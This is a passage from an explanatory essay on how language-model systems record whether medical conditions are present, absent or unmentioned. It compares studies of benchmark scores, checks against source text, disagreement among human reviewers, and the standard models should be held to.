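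Keeping the status in the database takes little effort and is right in principle. *CONTEXT-PCa* stores "true", "false" and "not mentioned" as separate values, so that a disease the record doesn't mention is never stored as absent. But a label has no effect unless the programs that read the database use it. Stinard tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 400 questions about patients' records. Adding status and time labels to the stored facts changed the score from 50.0% to 46.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the system also used the labels to choose which facts to retrieve for each type of question, the score rose to 60.2%.

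That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the model scored 59.2% when it was given all the patient's notes. The study's outside doctors compared the full system with a model given no records, so their ratings don't show whether the labels helped. Stinard has also founded a company that is exploring uses of the system.

Storing the original words beside every entry seems to be the most useful safeguard for the effort. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* describes a system for German nursing homes that did this for 219 entries, so that experts could check each one against the source text. They rejected 10% of the entries about mobility and daily life and 21% of those about medical history. A reviewer can't tell from "pneumonia: yes" alone that the entry is wrong, but can spot the mistake at once if the source text beside it reads "return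 if you develop signs of pneumonia".

Human reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. In Stinard's study, three doctors judged the same 100 answers. The two senior doctors accepted 46 and 39 as correct, and the resident accepted 65. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, one clinician routinely marked extractions as ambiguous when the source left out a drug's strength, while others approved them. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) found that several apparent errors by the model were mistakes in the experts' labels, including diagnoses the experts had missed.

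People also drop hedges. Belem and colleagues applied their measure to journalists' articles about the same scientific findings, and the certainty had changed in 23.9% of them. That was well below the models' rates, but the comparison wasn't fair, since the journalists may have had other information and weren't trying to preserve the wording.

Before a hospital or newsroom uses a model, the model should do at least as well as the people who do the job now, on the same documents and with the same answer key. Requiring it to make no errors would be unreasonable. None of these clinical studies measured how often doctors or records staff turn a "possible" into a diagnosis, so nobody yet knows what error rate a model has to match for the error that matters most here.
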